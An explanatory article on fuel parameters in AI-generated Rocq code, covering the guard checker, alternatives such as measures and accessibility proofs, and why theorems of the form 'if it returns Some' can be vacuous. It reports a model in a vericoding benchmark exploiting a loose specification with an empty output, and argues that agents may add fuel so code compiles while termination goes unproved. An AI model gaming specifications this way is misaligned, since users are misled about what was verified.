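# Fuel parameters in AI-generated Rocq code: what the resulting theorems prove and how to check them

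## What Rocq checks before it accepts a recursive function

Rocq is a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions and theorems in a formal language and checking their proofs. It was formerly called Coq, and most of the literature still uses that name. According to the release notes of the Rocq Prover (2025), the renaming was completed in version 9.0, on 12 March 2025. Researchers use Rocq for mathematics and for verified software, where a programmer writes a function and then proves that it meets its specification. Language models now write both the functions and the proofs.

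Rocq accepts a recursive function (one that calls itself) only if a built-in check can establish that the calls eventually end. When a function written by an AI model fails the check, one easy repair is to add a counter, called fuel, that drops by one at each call and stops the function at zero. The repaired function passes, but theorems about it can prove much less than they seem to.

### Functions, proofs and the kernel

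Like most programming languages, Rocq has types for data, such as `nat` for the natural numbers and `nat -> nat` for functions from numbers to numbers. In Rocq, propositions are types too, and a proof of a proposition is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of `forall n, P n` is a function that takes a number `n` and returns a proof of `P n`. The proposition `False` is a type with no values, so it should have no proof.

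Real proofs get long, and hardly anyone writes them out as expressions. Users instead give commands, called tactics, that build the expression (the "proof term") piece by piece. The kernel, a type checker at the core of the system, then verifies that the finished term has the type corresponding to the theorem. The manual of the Rocq Prover justifies this design by the de Bruijn criterion, which says that the part everyone has to trust should be small, while the rest can be complicated. Bugs in a tactic or wild guesses by a language model don't matter for a finished proof, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

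The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the intended one. According to the reference manual of Lean, another proof assistant built around a kernel, Lean's check marks are meaningful provided that the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. For example, suppose a theorem about a sorting function states only that the output is in order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies that theorem, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

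### Why every function has to terminate

Since proofs are functions, any looseness about functions is also looseness about proofs. Take this definition, in which `Fixpoint` is the keyword for a recursive function:

```coq
Fixpoint boom (n : nat) : False := boom n.
```

The definition of `boom` is well typed. To type-check a recursive definition, Rocq assumes that the function has its declared type and checks the body under that assumption. Here the body is `boom n`, which under the assumption has type `False`, as declared. But then `boom 0` would be a proof of `False`, which should have no proof, and every other proposition would follow from it. Tan and Forster (2025) use `boom` in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* to show why the logic depends on termination. The same function appears as `loop_false` in *Evaluation Function for Imp*, a chapter of the online Coq textbook Software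 Foundations. In Python or OCaml it would only be an infinite loop, because nobody reads the types of those languages as theorems.

A ban on recursive functions into `False` would not be enough. Tan and Forster give a second example whose type looks harmless:

```coq
Fixpoint inf (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => 0
  | S _ => S (inf n)
  end.
```

`inf` returns zero on zero, and on any other input `n` it returns `S (inf n)`. Unfolding the definition once at 1 gives `inf 1 = S (inf 1)`, so `inf 1` is a natural number equal to its own successor. Induction proves that no such number exists, which again yields `False`. The ban therefore has to cover ordinary functions on numbers, including ones that nobody means to use in a proof.

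Rocq has a switch that turns the check off, and Tan and Forster use it to make Rocq accept these two definitions. Any proof that depends on `boom` is worthless.

### Structural recursion and the guard checker

The recursion that Rocq allows follows the way data is put together. A natural number in Rocq is either `O`, which is zero, or `S n`, the successor of a number `n`. Three is `S (S (S O))`. Every number has finitely many layers of `S`, so a function that peels off at least one layer before each call to itself must reach the bottom. Addition works like this:

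```coq
Fixpoint add (n m : nat) {struct n} : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => m
  | S n' => S (add n' m)
  end.
```

The `match` takes the first argument apart. If it is `O`, the sum is `m`. If it has the form `S n'`, then `n'` is what was under the outermost `S`, and the function calls itself on `n'`. So `add 2 1` unfolds to `S (add 1 1)`, then to `S (S (add 0 1))`, then to `S (S 1)`, which is 3. This is structural recursion, in which each recursive call is on a piece obtained by taking the input apart. Proof by induction works the same way. In the Rocq Prover manual, the induction principle for numbers is a recursive function that gets its proof for `S p` by calling itself on `p`.

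The kernel's guard checker enforces this. The annotation `{struct n}` names the argument that must shrink; without an annotation, Rocq tries the arguments from left to right until one works. The checker then goes through the function body and tracks which variables stand for pieces of that argument. A `match` on the argument introduces such variables, and a `match` on one of the pieces introduces deeper ones, which also count. Every recursive call must pass a recognisably smaller expression for the shrinking argument, and Rocq rejects the whole definition if any call doesn't.

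The manual's example of a failure is `wrongplus`, a version of addition that matches on its second argument, `m`, while its annotation names the first, `n`. Rocq rejects it because the recursive call has `n` in the annotated position "instead of a subterm of" `n`. The function would terminate, since `m` gets smaller with every call, and Rocq accepts it if the annotation names `m` instead.

The check depends on how an expression is written, so Rocq may accept one expression and reject another with the same value. The slides for the talk by Tan and Forster give the example of a division function that, on input `S k`, calls itself on `minus k n`. To decide whether `minus k n` is small enough, the checker looks inside the definition of `minus`. If `minus` is written to return a literal `O` when its first argument is `O`, Rocq rejects the division function, because that `O` is a fresh constructor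 and not part of the input. If `minus` returns its first argument in that case instead, Rocq accepts the division function, even though the two versions of `minus` agree on every input.

*Well-founded recursion in Rocq* (Pennings, 2025) describes the same problem with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Rocq rejected the natural definition with the message "Cannot guess decreasing argument of fix", although the second argument strictly decreases at each call. Rocq accepted the definition after one case was rephrased to name the predecessor of that argument. This worked because the remainder simplifies to a subtraction, and the standard library defines subtraction in a way that Rocq counts as returning a piece of its input.

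These rules are intricate and hard to get right. According to Tan and Forster, Christine Paulin-Mohring implemented the first guard checker in 1994. Other contributors loosened it in 2012 and 2024 and tightened it in 2014 and 2022, and it is now about a thousand lines of OCaml with no exact abstract specification. The checker is part of the kernel, so its bugs are kernel bugs. The Rocq Prover's release notes for version 9.1 (2025) list a fix for incorrect guard checking that had led to inconsistencies. More errors came to light in August 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a hole, present since Coq 8.20, that let Rocq accept a non-terminating definition and derive a proof of `False` from it. The proof needed no axioms, and `Print Assumptions`, the command that lists a theorem's assumptions, showed no problem. A second Red Hat advisory (2026) describes another such hole, and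 Rocq 9.2.0 closed both. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* covers a third, which needs two added axioms, and records a proposed fix that the developers had not yet merged.

All three holes require contrived definitions, and nobody is likely to trigger one by accident while writing a function on lists. But a reader who checks proofs from a source that might exploit such a hole has good reason to use Rocq 9.2.0 or later.

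### A function that ends and that Rocq rejects

Now for a function where the checker errs in the other direction. Let `bits n` be the number of binary digits of n, with `bits 0 = 0` by convention. Five is 101 in binary, so `bits 5 = 3`. The obvious way to compute it is to halve the number, rounding down, until nothing is left, and to count the halvings:

```coq
Fixpoint div2 (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
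  | S (S k) => S (div2 k)
  | _ => O
  end.
```

Fixpoint bits (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => O
  | S _ => S (bits (div2 n))
  end.
```

Rocq accepts `div2` because the function strips two layers of `S` from its argument and calls itself on what remains, which is still a piece of that argument. It rejects `bits` because the recursive call is on `div2 n`, which is not a variable that came out of a `match` on `n`. The checker can look inside `div2`, as it did with `minus`, but `div2` wraps a new `S` around its result at every step, so it returns a newly built number rather than a piece of `n`. LaBRI's exercise *A well-specified log with recursion on an ad-hoc predicate* computes logarithms by halving in the same way, and has students use a special predicate to get the definition accepted.

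The checker rejects this definition because it must decide for all `n` at once from the text of the definition, and nothing in that text connects `div2 n` to a layer of `n`. As a value, half of five is a piece of five, since removing three layers from `S (S (S (S (S O))))` leaves `S (S O)`.

`bits` always terminates, because half of a positive number, rounded down, is smaller than the number, and natural numbers can't decrease forever. Starting from a million, it reaches zero after 20 halvings. But the guard checker does no arithmetic, so someone has to prove that halving a positive number makes it smaller. Some rejections of this kind are unavoidable, since no algorithm can recognise every terminating function.

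Programmers run into this restriction fairly often. In the Stack Overflow question *coq unary to binary convertion*, user4035 had a function, `bits`, that turns a natural number into its binary digits by repeated halving. Rocq rejected it because the recursive call had a "principal argument equal to "q" instead of a subterm of "n"", where `q` was the halved number. The poster knew that `q` was always less than `n` and asked how to get Rocq to accept the function. One can either supply a proof that the argument gets smaller or rewrite `bits` with fuel, a separate argument that shrinks in a way the checker accepts.

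### Missing answers

A function with a stopping counter needs something to return when it has to stop early. Rocq's usual device is the option type:

```coq
Inductive option (X : Type) : Type :=
  | Some (x : X)
  | None.
```

A value of type `option nat` is either `Some y`, which contains a number y, or `None`, which contains no number. Code must `match` on the value and handle both cases before it can use the number. If a function returned a dummy 0 of type `nat` instead of `None`, its caller couldn't tell it from a real 0. Nowak and Rusu (2023), who add while loops to a small imperative language inside Coq, use `None` to represent a computation that never finishes.

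Their example program also shows the difference between partial and total correctness. It computes the length of a linked list by following each element's pointer to the next, so it runs forever if the pointers form a cycle. The program is still *partially correct*, because every answer it returns is right. A program is *totally correct* if it also returns an answer for every allowed input. The linked-list program is therefore totally correct if only lists that end are allowed, just as a division function can be totally correct without returning an answer for a zero divisor.

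The correct output of `bits` on a positive input n is the y for which 2^(y−1) ≤ n < 2^y. If Rocq accepted `bits` with the type `nat -> nat`, partial and total correctness would be equivalent. Every accepted function returns a value on every input, and that value would have to be a number, so proving that the numbers are right would prove total correctness. With the type `nat -> option nat`, partial correctness no longer implies total correctness. The guard checker still guarantees that the function returns a value, but that value may be `None`. A function can therefore terminate on every input, as Rocq requires, and return `None` every time.

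People, not language models, invented these techniques. In *Preuve de programmes fonctionnels (2)*, Filliâtre (2005) taught master's students in Paris to add an artificial argument that limits the number of recursive calls, a technique called *récursion bornée* (bounded recursion). The 2020 edition of the Software Foundations chapter adds the same kind of argument to an interpreter, a function that runs programs, and compares it to gas in a tank.

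## Getting a rejected function accepted: fuel and its alternatives

Language models run into the guard checker even on easy tasks. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write a Rocq specification for each of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. The three best models, all from late 2025, produced 156 specifications that did not compile. In 26 of them (17%), the guard checker had rejected a recursive definition.

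| Model | Specifications that failed to compile | Of these, rejected recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 66 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 36 | 5 |
| Total | 156 | 26 |

Mixed-up types (45%) and missing imports (22%) were more common causes of failure. The guard checker rejected about one in twenty of the 492 specifications the three models wrote. The rate must be higher for recursive definitions, because most specifications didn't contain one. The models used `Fixpoint` in 34% to 44% of cases, about as often as the human experts did. Yang and colleagues describe the typical rejected definition as mathematically sound recursion in a Python style.

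Their example is a specification for `fib4`, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The model's function, `fib4_seq`, lists the first four values and then handles all larger inputs with this branch:

```coq
| S (S (S (S m))) =>
    fib4_seq (S (S (S m))) + fib4_seq (S (S m)) +
    fib4_seq (S m) + fib4_seq m
```

Rocq rejected the call on `S m`. According to the error message, the argument should have been one of the variables `n0`, `n1`, `n2` and `m`. Of these, the model had written only `m`. Rocq generated the other three while removing the four layers of `S` one at a time, and `n2` is the number left after three layers, which is `S m`. The model therefore had the right number, but it built that number by applying `S` to `m`, and the checker requires a variable that came out of the `match`.

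The repair is to name the intermediate pieces, which Rocq allows with the keyword `as`:

```coq
| S ((S ((S ((S m) as c)) as b)) as a) =>
    fib4_seq a + fib4_seq b + fib4_seq c + fib4_seq m
```

The new branch is ugly, but it computes the same values and needs neither fuel nor a proof. Someone who adds fuel to `fib4_seq` has misread the error message. The study doesn't show how the models would have responded to that message, because the researchers discarded every specification that failed to compile.

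### Adding fuel to `bits`

Naming pieces doesn't help with `bits`, the function that counts binary digits by halving. A `match` can only reach a fixed number of layers into `n`, and half of `n` may lie any number of layers down. The quick repair is fuel:

```coq
Fixpoint bits_f (fuel n : nat) : option nat :=
  match fuel with
  | O => None
  | S k =>
      match n with
      | O => Some 0
      | S _ =>
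          match bits_f k (div2 n) with
          | Some y => Some (S y)
          | None => None
          end
      end
  end.
```

At fuel 0 the function returns `None`. At fuel `S k` it returns `Some 0` if `n` is zero, since there are no digits to count. Otherwise it calls itself on half of `n` with fuel `k` and adds one to the result, or returns `None` if that call ran out of fuel. Rocq accepts the definition because `k` comes from a `match` on `fuel`, which makes the recursion structural on the fuel. The checker places no condition on the second argument.

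For 13, which is 1101 in binary, the halvings go 13, 6, 3, 1, 0. That makes five calls, and the function needs fuel 5:

| Fuel | n | Result of the call |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | `Some 4` |
| 4 | 6 | `Some 3` |
| 3 | 3 | `Some 2` |
| 2 | 1 | `Some 1` |
| 1 | 0 | `Some 0` |

The calls go down the table, and the results come back up. With fuel 4 the result is `None`, even though the last call is on 0 and has nothing left to halve, because `bits_f` matches on the fuel before it matches on `n`. If the two matches are swapped, fuel 4 is enough.

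Nowak and Rusu give a general recipe for doing the same to any recursive function. The body of the function becomes a separate function `F`, which takes as an extra argument the function to call wherever the original would call itself. The fuelled function returns `None` at zero, and at `S k` it runs `F`, passing the version with fuel `k` as the extra argument. The recipe doesn't depend on why, or whether, the original function terminates. Applied to `boom`, the function that would have proved `False`, it gives a harmless function that returns `None` for every amount of fuel.

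### Returning a default value at exhaustion

The `option` type is a nuisance, since every caller has to deal with `None`. Some authors avoid it by returning an ordinary value when the fuel runs out:

```coq
Fixpoint bits_d (fuel n : nat) : nat :=
  match fuel with
  | O => 0
  | S k =>
      match n with
      | O => 0
      | S _ => S (bits_d k (div2 n))
      end
  end.
```

Given 13 and fuel 3, `bits_d` counts the halvings from 13 to 6, from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Then it runs out of fuel, counts 0 for the remaining digit, and returns 3. The right answer is 4, but nothing in the output marks the 3 as wrong. In general, `bits_d` returns the smaller of the number of digits and the fuel. A version with the fuel fixed at 10 would be correct for every number up to 1023 and would return 10 for every larger number.

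`bits_d` is riskier to run than `bits_f`, but it is harder to prove a misleading theorem about it. The statement "for all fuel and all n, the answer is the number of digits" is false for `bits_d`, so it can't be proved. Any true version has to state explicitly that there is enough fuel. In a theorem about `bits_f`, the condition "if it returns `Some y`" also excludes runs without enough fuel, but a reader is much less likely to notice it.

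A default is safe if the fuel never runs out. The compiler of the programming language Aver relies on this when it translates recursive functions for Lean and for Dafny, a language with automated program verification. It generates a fuelled helper and a wrapper that users call. The wrapper computes the fuel from the input. For example, if a function counts an integer n down by one at each call, the wrapper supplies |n| + 1. The compiler translates recursion on lists into plain structural recursion without fuel, and it issues a warning when a function fits none of its supported patterns.

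### Alternatives to fuel

Rocq users have several other ways to get `bits` accepted. Some require a measure, a natural number that is computed from the arguments and gets smaller with every recursive call. The methods also differ in how well the function runs inside Rocq and in the code that extraction produces. Extraction translates Rocq functions into ordinary code, such as OCaml, and erases the proofs.

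| Method | Proof needed before Rocq accepts the function | Runs inside Rocq | Extracted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural rewriting | None | Yes | Natural |
| `Function` with a measure | Measure decreases | Yes, if the proofs can unfold | Natural |
| `Program Fixpoint` with a measure | Measure decreases | Awkwardly | Cluttered |
| Equations plugin | Argument or measure decreases | Yes | Cluttered |
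| Accessibility proof | Argument decreases | Yes, if the accessibility proof can unfold | Natural |
| Inductive relation | None | No | None |
| Guard check switched off | None | Yes, but it may run forever | Natural |
| Fuel | None | Yes | Keeps the fuel and the `option` |

Structural rewriting is the best choice where it works, as it does for `fib4_seq`. For `bits`, it means switching from `nat` to the binary numbers in Rocq's standard library. These are built up digit by digit, so a function can count the digits by removing one at a time. The author has to notice this option, and then convert between the two kinds of number wherever the rest of the development uses `nat`.

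The methods that use a measure all depend on the fact that `div2 n < n` whenever n is not zero. Half of 1 is 0, which is smaller than 1. Any larger number has the form `S (S k)`, and its half is `S (div2 k)`. Since `div2 k` is at most `k`, this half is at most `S k`, which is smaller than `S (S k)`. The Rocq Prover manual includes, as a worked example, a proof of a few lines that `div2 k` is at most `k`.

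With that fact in hand, the `Function` command accepts something close to the original definition:

```coq
Function bits (n : nat) {measure id n} : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => 0
  | S _ => S (bits (div2 n))
  end.
```

Here `id n` is `n`, so the measure is the number itself. The user must prove that the measure decreases, and Rocq then generates an equation for unfolding the function and an induction principle that follows its calls. Pennings, who tried the methods on Euclid's algorithm, found that the function doesn't compute if this proof ends with `Qed`, because Rocq cannot unfold the proof during evaluation. The user has to end it with `Defined` instead. `Function` also requires recursive calls to be at the ends of the branches, and two functions that call each other cannot use a measure. The manual classes the command as legacy and recommends Equations for new projects.

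Equations, a plugin that has to be installed separately, produces definitions that are easy to read and that compute even when the proofs are opaque. It also supplies the lemmas needed to reason about the function afterwards. The extracted OCaml is worse, because the plugin packs the arguments into a pair and the generated code keeps unpacking it. Pennings advises against `Program Fixpoint`, which has a similar extraction problem and several others. The usual simplification tactic, `simpl`, cannot unfold the function, and the lemma that can unfold it depends on an assumption about when two functions are equal.

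Leroy (2024), in *Well-founded recursion done right*, reports using and teaching a mixture of such tools for twenty years before settling on a simpler method. It makes a proof into the argument that shrinks. A number is accessible if every smaller number is accessible, so a proof that `n` is accessible contains proofs for all the numbers below it. Those inner proofs are pieces of the outer one, and the guard checker treats them as such. In this style `bits` becomes:

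```coq
Fixpoint bits_rec (n : nat) (ACC : Acc lt n) {struct ACC} : nat :=
  match Nat.eq_dec n 0 with
  | left _ => 0
  | right NE =>
      S (bits_rec (div2 n) (Acc_inv ACC (div2_lt n NE)))
  end.
```

`ACC` is a proof that `n` is accessible, `NE` is a proof that `n` is not zero, and `div2_lt` is the lemma that halving a nonzero number makes it smaller. `Acc_inv` uses these to extract from `ACC` the proof that `div2 n` is accessible. A wrapper supplies the first accessibility proof from the standard library.

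The extra argument serves the same purpose as fuel, but an accessibility proof cannot run out before the computation ends, so the function returns a plain `nat`. Extraction also erases the argument because it is a proof, leaving the OCaml function a programmer would have written by hand. Fuel is an ordinary number, so it stays in the extracted program, where it can still run out. The drawback of the accessibility method is readability, which Pennings rates a little lower than Leroy does. Geuvers and Pennings (2026), in *A systematic approach to "Well-founded recursion done right"*, have since turned the method into a design pattern for both definitions and the proofs about them.

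An inductive relation avoids the question of termination by not defining a function at all. It states when `y` is the correct answer for `n`:

```coq
Inductive bits_rel : nat -> nat -> Prop :=
  | bits_zero : bits_rel 0 0
  | bits_half n y :
      n <> 0 -> bits_rel (div2 n) y -> bits_rel n (S y).
```

Rocq accepts this at once. A proof of `bits_rel 13 4` uses the second rule four times and the first rule once. But someone has to supply the 4, because Rocq cannot evaluate a relation, and ordinary extraction produces no program from it. A relation is therefore more useful as a specification for `bits_f` than as a replacement. Relations have drawbacks even as specifications. Yang and colleagues prepared two versions of their human-written specifications, one of which banned `Fixpoint`. The version with the ban took more lines of code, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded much less often at proving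 test cases against it.

The last option is to switch off the guard check, as Tan and Forster did for `boom`. SimonBoulier (2019), *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, added the command for this, `Unset Guard Checking`. With the check off, Rocq accepts the original `bits`. For any theorem that depends on the function, `Print Assumptions` then lists `bits` as "assumed to be guarded". The assumption is true for `bits`, but the reader has to take that on trust.

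The measure and accessibility methods require a function that terminates on every allowed input. An interpreter for a programming language doesn't, because some programs run forever. For such functions, fuel and a relation are both reasonable choices. Nowak and Rusu, who call fuel "somewhat ad-hoc", offer a third. Under certain conditions on the body `F`, they define what the function would return with infinite fuel, so that the programmer can write the program first and prove termination later, for the inputs where it holds.

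### Why an agent might pick fuel

In many AI coding systems, the model writes code, a program compiles it and sends back any errors, and the model revises until the errors are gone. This loop probably favours fuel, though that is an inference from how the tools work, not a measured result.

If the guard checker rejects `bits`, the model can remove the error in one edit by adding fuel, which creates no new proof obligation. Adding a measure requires a proof, and if that fails, the model has to try again. Equations may not be installed. Of the other methods that need no proof, a relation cannot be run, switching off the check leaves a trace in `Print Assumptions`, and structural rewriting takes an idea that the error message may not suggest. Fuel has none of these drawbacks. It also makes proving theorems about the function easier, because a theorem that begins "if it returns `Some y`" holds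 trivially when the fuel runs out.

A human under time pressure has the same incentives, but usually knows that adding fuel to `bits` puts off the question of termination. Someone reading a model's final message may learn only that the file compiles and the theorem is proved.

The nearest published observation concerns Lean, which also requires functions to terminate. In *Proving the Coding Interview*, Dougherty and Mehta (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet programming problems with theorems to prove about the solutions, and returned the compiler's output to the model after each attempt. A person who also attempted one of the problems, finding the cheapest way to win over a group of voters, needed ten hours for the function alone because two recursive helpers required termination proofs. In its main function, Sonnet used a loop over the numbers from 0 to n, which stops by construction and needs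 no such proof.

A loop with a fixed bound is similar to fuel, and Sonnet's solution even has a default value. If the loop finds no way to win, the function returns a cost of 0, the same as when every vote is free. Neither the person nor the model proved anything nontrivial about their function. Dougherty and Mehta noticed that Sonnet used loops like this to solve many of the problems, and they expect proofs about such code to be unwieldy because it lacks the recursive structure that induction follows.

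That is a detailed look at one problem, in another language and with a model from 2024. None of this work shows how often AI-written Rocq uses fuel. Yang and colleagues counted rejected definitions but did not look at repairs. A simple way to find out would be to give a model a few hundred rejected functions with their error messages, and record which repair it makes for each and whether it then proves anything about termination.

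### The costs of fuel

*Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) lists the practical drawbacks of fuel. Property-based testing checks a property on many randomly generated inputs, and the programs that generate those inputs are often recursive. A generator of random trees, for example, may flip a coin at each step to decide whether to stop or grow two more branches. No argument shrinks from one call to the next, so such a generator needs fuel in QuickChick, the main property-based testing tool for Rocq.

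Authors then have to write and read code unrelated to the generator's purpose. Everyone who uses the result has to handle the case where the fuel ran out. Someone has to choose an amount of fuel, and may choose too little. Proofs have to deal with termination and correctness at the same time. `bits_f` has the same problems, except that an author can avoid the last one by proving only partial correctness.

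Fuel can also change what a program computes. One generator in Ng and colleagues' paper picks two random numbers from 5 to 10 and tries again until they are in order. Without a limit on attempts, it returns each in-order pair with equal probability. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 are in order, so each attempt fails with probability 5/12. A version with fuel for three attempts would return `None` about 7% of the time, and the in-order pairs would be equally likely only among runs that return a pair. Ng and colleagues avoid the problem by working in Lean, which has a feature for defining recursive functions of this kind without a termination proof.

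### Asking a model for a termination argument

Fuel is harder to excuse because models can often produce real termination arguments. In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) tested this in ACL2s, a version of the theorem prover ACL2. They gave a model a recursive function and asked for a measure. ACL2s then tried to prove that the measure decreases at every recursive call. If the proof failed, the system searched for a counterexample and sent the model either the counterexample or the prover's diagnosis.

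The test set had 42 functions, taken from a university course and from past competitions for automatic termination provers. The stronger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems. The termination analysis built into ACL2s solved 65% and 63%, respectively.

Some of these functions are much harder than `bits`. One takes two numbers, a and b, and calls itself on 3a and 2b as long as a is positive and smaller than b. Both numbers grow, so neither can serve as the measure. The model found that 3b/a, rounded down, works if the measure is set to 0 once that condition fails. Starting from a = 2 and b = 5, the pairs are (2, 5), (6, 10), (18, 20) and (54, 40), and the measure goes 7, 5, 3, 0. The model succeeded in only two of twenty attempts, and this function was near the limit of what it could do.

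Since the model might have seen public problems during training, Medley and Manolios also built new ones by joining two functions into one, with a Boolean argument that selects which one runs. The sum of the two original measures is always a measure for the combined function. But the model often failed on combinations of functions it could handle separately, even when the prompt explained how to split them. ACL2s does this splitting well because its analysis breaks a function into individual loops. When ACL2s split the functions and the model supplied a measure for each loop, they solved 39% more of the new problems than the model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis.

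Both models did best when they were given the error from their latest attempt without the history of earlier ones. Proposals from gpt-oss-120b failed more often because of errors like unbalanced parentheses than because of the termination proof itself.

Rocq requires somewhat more than ACL2s. In these experiments the model only had to supply a formula, and the prover looked for the proof, whereas in Rocq someone usually has to write at least part of the proof too. But gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU, so its scores are a low estimate of what the best current models could do. For a function like `bits`, where the measure is the input itself and the proof has two short cases, it is reasonable to tell a model to supply a measure and to use fuel only if it can explain why no measure exists.

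A measure is also useful to an author who keeps the fuel. If a natural number falls with every recursive call, it can fall at most as many times as its starting value, so one more than that value is always enough fuel. For `bits_f` this means fuel n + 1. An input of 13 then gets 14 units when it needs only five, but a wrapper can compute this amount from n before calling the function.

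## What a "returns Some implies" theorem proves, and which broken functions satisfy it

The usual theorem about a fuelled function has a condition in it: for every amount of fuel, *if* the function returns `Some y` on an input x, then y is right for x. For `bits_f`, which counts the binary digits of n, it looks like this:

```coq
Definition is_bits (n k : nat) : Prop :=
  n < 2 ^ k /\ (0 < n -> 2 ^ (k - 1) <= n).
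```

Theorem bits_f_correct : forall fuel n k,
  bits_f fuel n = Some k -> is_bits n k.
```

For each positive n, `is_bits n k` holds for exactly one k. For example, `is_bits 13 k` holds only for k = 4, because 8 ≤ 13 < 16. When n = 0, it holds for every k, because the lower bound applies only to positive numbers.

The proof is by induction on the fuel. With no fuel, the function returns `None`, so the hypothesis `None = Some k` is false and the case is trivial. With fuel left and n positive, a result of k comes from a result of k − 1 on half of n, and doubling the bounds for the half gives the bounds for n. The only exception is n = 1, because its half is 0 and `is_bits` accepts any result for 0. This case needs a separate proof that if `bits_f` returns `Some k` on 0, then k = 0.

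The theorem can rule out some mistakes. Suppose the generated code omits adding one after the recursive call, so it returns `Some y` where it should return `Some (S y)`. Given enough fuel, the function returns `Some 0` for 13, which makes the theorem false because 13 is not below 2^0 = 1. But if the code omits the halving instead, and calls `bits_f k n` rather than `bits_f k (div2 n)`, the function returns `None` for every positive number and the theorem is still true.

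### A function that never answers

The extreme case is a function that has lost both the halving and the base case:

```coq
Fixpoint bits_loop (fuel n : nat) : option nat :=
  match fuel with
  | O => None
  | S k =>
      match bits_loop k n with
      | Some y => Some (S y)
      | None => None
      end
  end.
```

Rocq accepts `bits_loop` for the same reason as `bits_f`. The function calls itself on the same n until the fuel is gone, and the `None` at the bottom comes back up through every call. A short induction proves this, and the correctness theorem follows:

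```coq
Lemma bits_loop_none : forall fuel n, bits_loop fuel n = None.
Proof.
  induction fuel as [| k IH]; intros n; simpl.
  - reflexivity.
  - rewrite IH. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Theorem bits_loop_correct :
  forall (P : nat -> nat -> Prop) fuel n y,
  bits_loop fuel n = Some y -> P n y.
Proof.
  intros P fuel n y H.
  rewrite bits_loop_none in H. discriminate H.
Qed.
```

At fuel 0 the function returns `None` by definition. At fuel `S k` it returns `None` if the inner call does, which the induction hypothesis `IH` guarantees. In the theorem, the lemma turns the hypothesis `H` into `None = Some y`, which is impossible, so the tactic `discriminate` finishes the proof.

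The proof works for any `P`, so `bits_loop` is partially correct for every property. For example, it is partially correct both as a binary digit counter and as a square root function. `P` can even be `False` for every pair of numbers. The theorem then becomes "if `bits_loop` returns `Some y`, then `False`", which means that `bits_loop` never returns `Some`.

Partial correctness has always held for programs that never terminate. Software Foundations' *Hoare Logic, Part I* introduces a classic system for reasoning about imperative programs and uses it to prove that an endless loop satisfies every precondition and postcondition. The rule for loops lets us assume that the loop's condition is false after the loop. This loop's condition is always true, so the assumption is a contradiction, and any postcondition follows from it.

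Professional users of verification tools have run into this too. In *Partial correctness explained to children!*, a message to the mailing list of the C analysis platform Frama-C, Pariente (2008) described a function that stores 3 at an address in an endless loop. Automatic provers had verified the postcondition that the address holds 4. Moy (2008) replied under the same title that the postcondition was about a state the program never reaches, where every proposition is true. The Frama-C plugin involved did not require a proof that loops end unless the user asked for one.

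An endless loop in C at least hangs when someone runs it. `bits_loop` comes back with `None`, and it has passed Rocq's termination check.

Language models do submit programs of this kind. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in writing formally verified programs, includes a Lean task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required that x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. If the result is empty, both halves are false for every x, so the specification holds for any input, and a model exploited this. The specification also had a part labelled "program termination", but this didn't rule out an empty list, because every Lean function returns a value.

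### Why removing answers never breaks the theorem

Between `bits_f` and `bits_loop` lies a whole range of functions that answer on some inputs and not on others. All of them satisfy the theorem, provided that their answers are also answers of `bits_f`. The general fact takes three lines to prove:

```coq
Theorem fewer_answers :
  forall (X Y : Type) (P : X -> Y -> Prop)
         (f g : nat -> X -> option Y),
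  (forall fuel x y, f fuel x = Some y -> P x y) ->
  (forall fuel x y, g fuel x = Some y ->
     exists fuel', f fuel' x = Some y) ->
  forall fuel x y, g fuel x = Some y -> P x y.
Proof.
  intros X Y P f g Hf Hg fuel x y H.
  destruct (Hg fuel x y H) as [fuel' H'].
  exact (Hf fuel' x y H').
Qed.
```

Here `f` satisfies the theorem, and `g` gives only answers that `f` also gives, perhaps with a different amount of fuel. If `g` returns `y` on `x`, then `f` does too, and the theorem about `f` guarantees `P x y`.

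`P` can be viewed as a set of acceptable input–output pairs, and a function as the set of pairs it produces. The theorem then means that the function's set lies inside `P`. Removing pairs from that set keeps it inside `P`, even if none are left. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) uses the same picture to check whether a patch to a C program has broken anything. In its model, an input on which a function runs forever contributes no pairs. The paper therefore lists among its assumptions that its guarantee does not cover a patch that makes a function loop where it used to return.

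A function that always returns `None` satisfies every theorem of this form, so no such theorem can prove that a function ever returns an answer.

A stricter `P` rules out more wrong answers, but it can't rule out a function that never returns `Some`. Adding `n = 0 -> k = 0` to `is_bits` is a good idea because it fixes the answer for zero, but such a function still satisfies the theorem. If `P` is `False`, the strictest choice, only such functions satisfy it. Proving several theorems of this form doesn't help either, since proving one for `P` and one for `Q` is equivalent to proving one for "`P` and `Q`".

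Ruling out missing answers requires a different form of theorem. Nowak and Rusu prove both kinds about their program for the length of a linked list. Two of their theorems describe what the program returns if it finishes. A third, `length_terminates`, states that on a list of length `len` the program finishes and returns `len`. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for programs that AI agents verify, where the target is partial correctness and a termination theorem is "a separate obligation". For fuelled functions, the separate obligation is sufficiency, meaning that for every allowed input there is some amount of fuel with which the function returns `Some`.

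### Two versions of `bits` that answer sometimes

`bits_loop` would not survive a single test. More plausible mistakes leave some answers in place. The version that forgets to halve, here called `bits_same`, differs from `bits_f` in one expression:

```coq
      | S _ =>
          match bits_same k n with  (* bits_f has div2 n *)
          | Some y => Some (S y)
          | None => None
          end
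```

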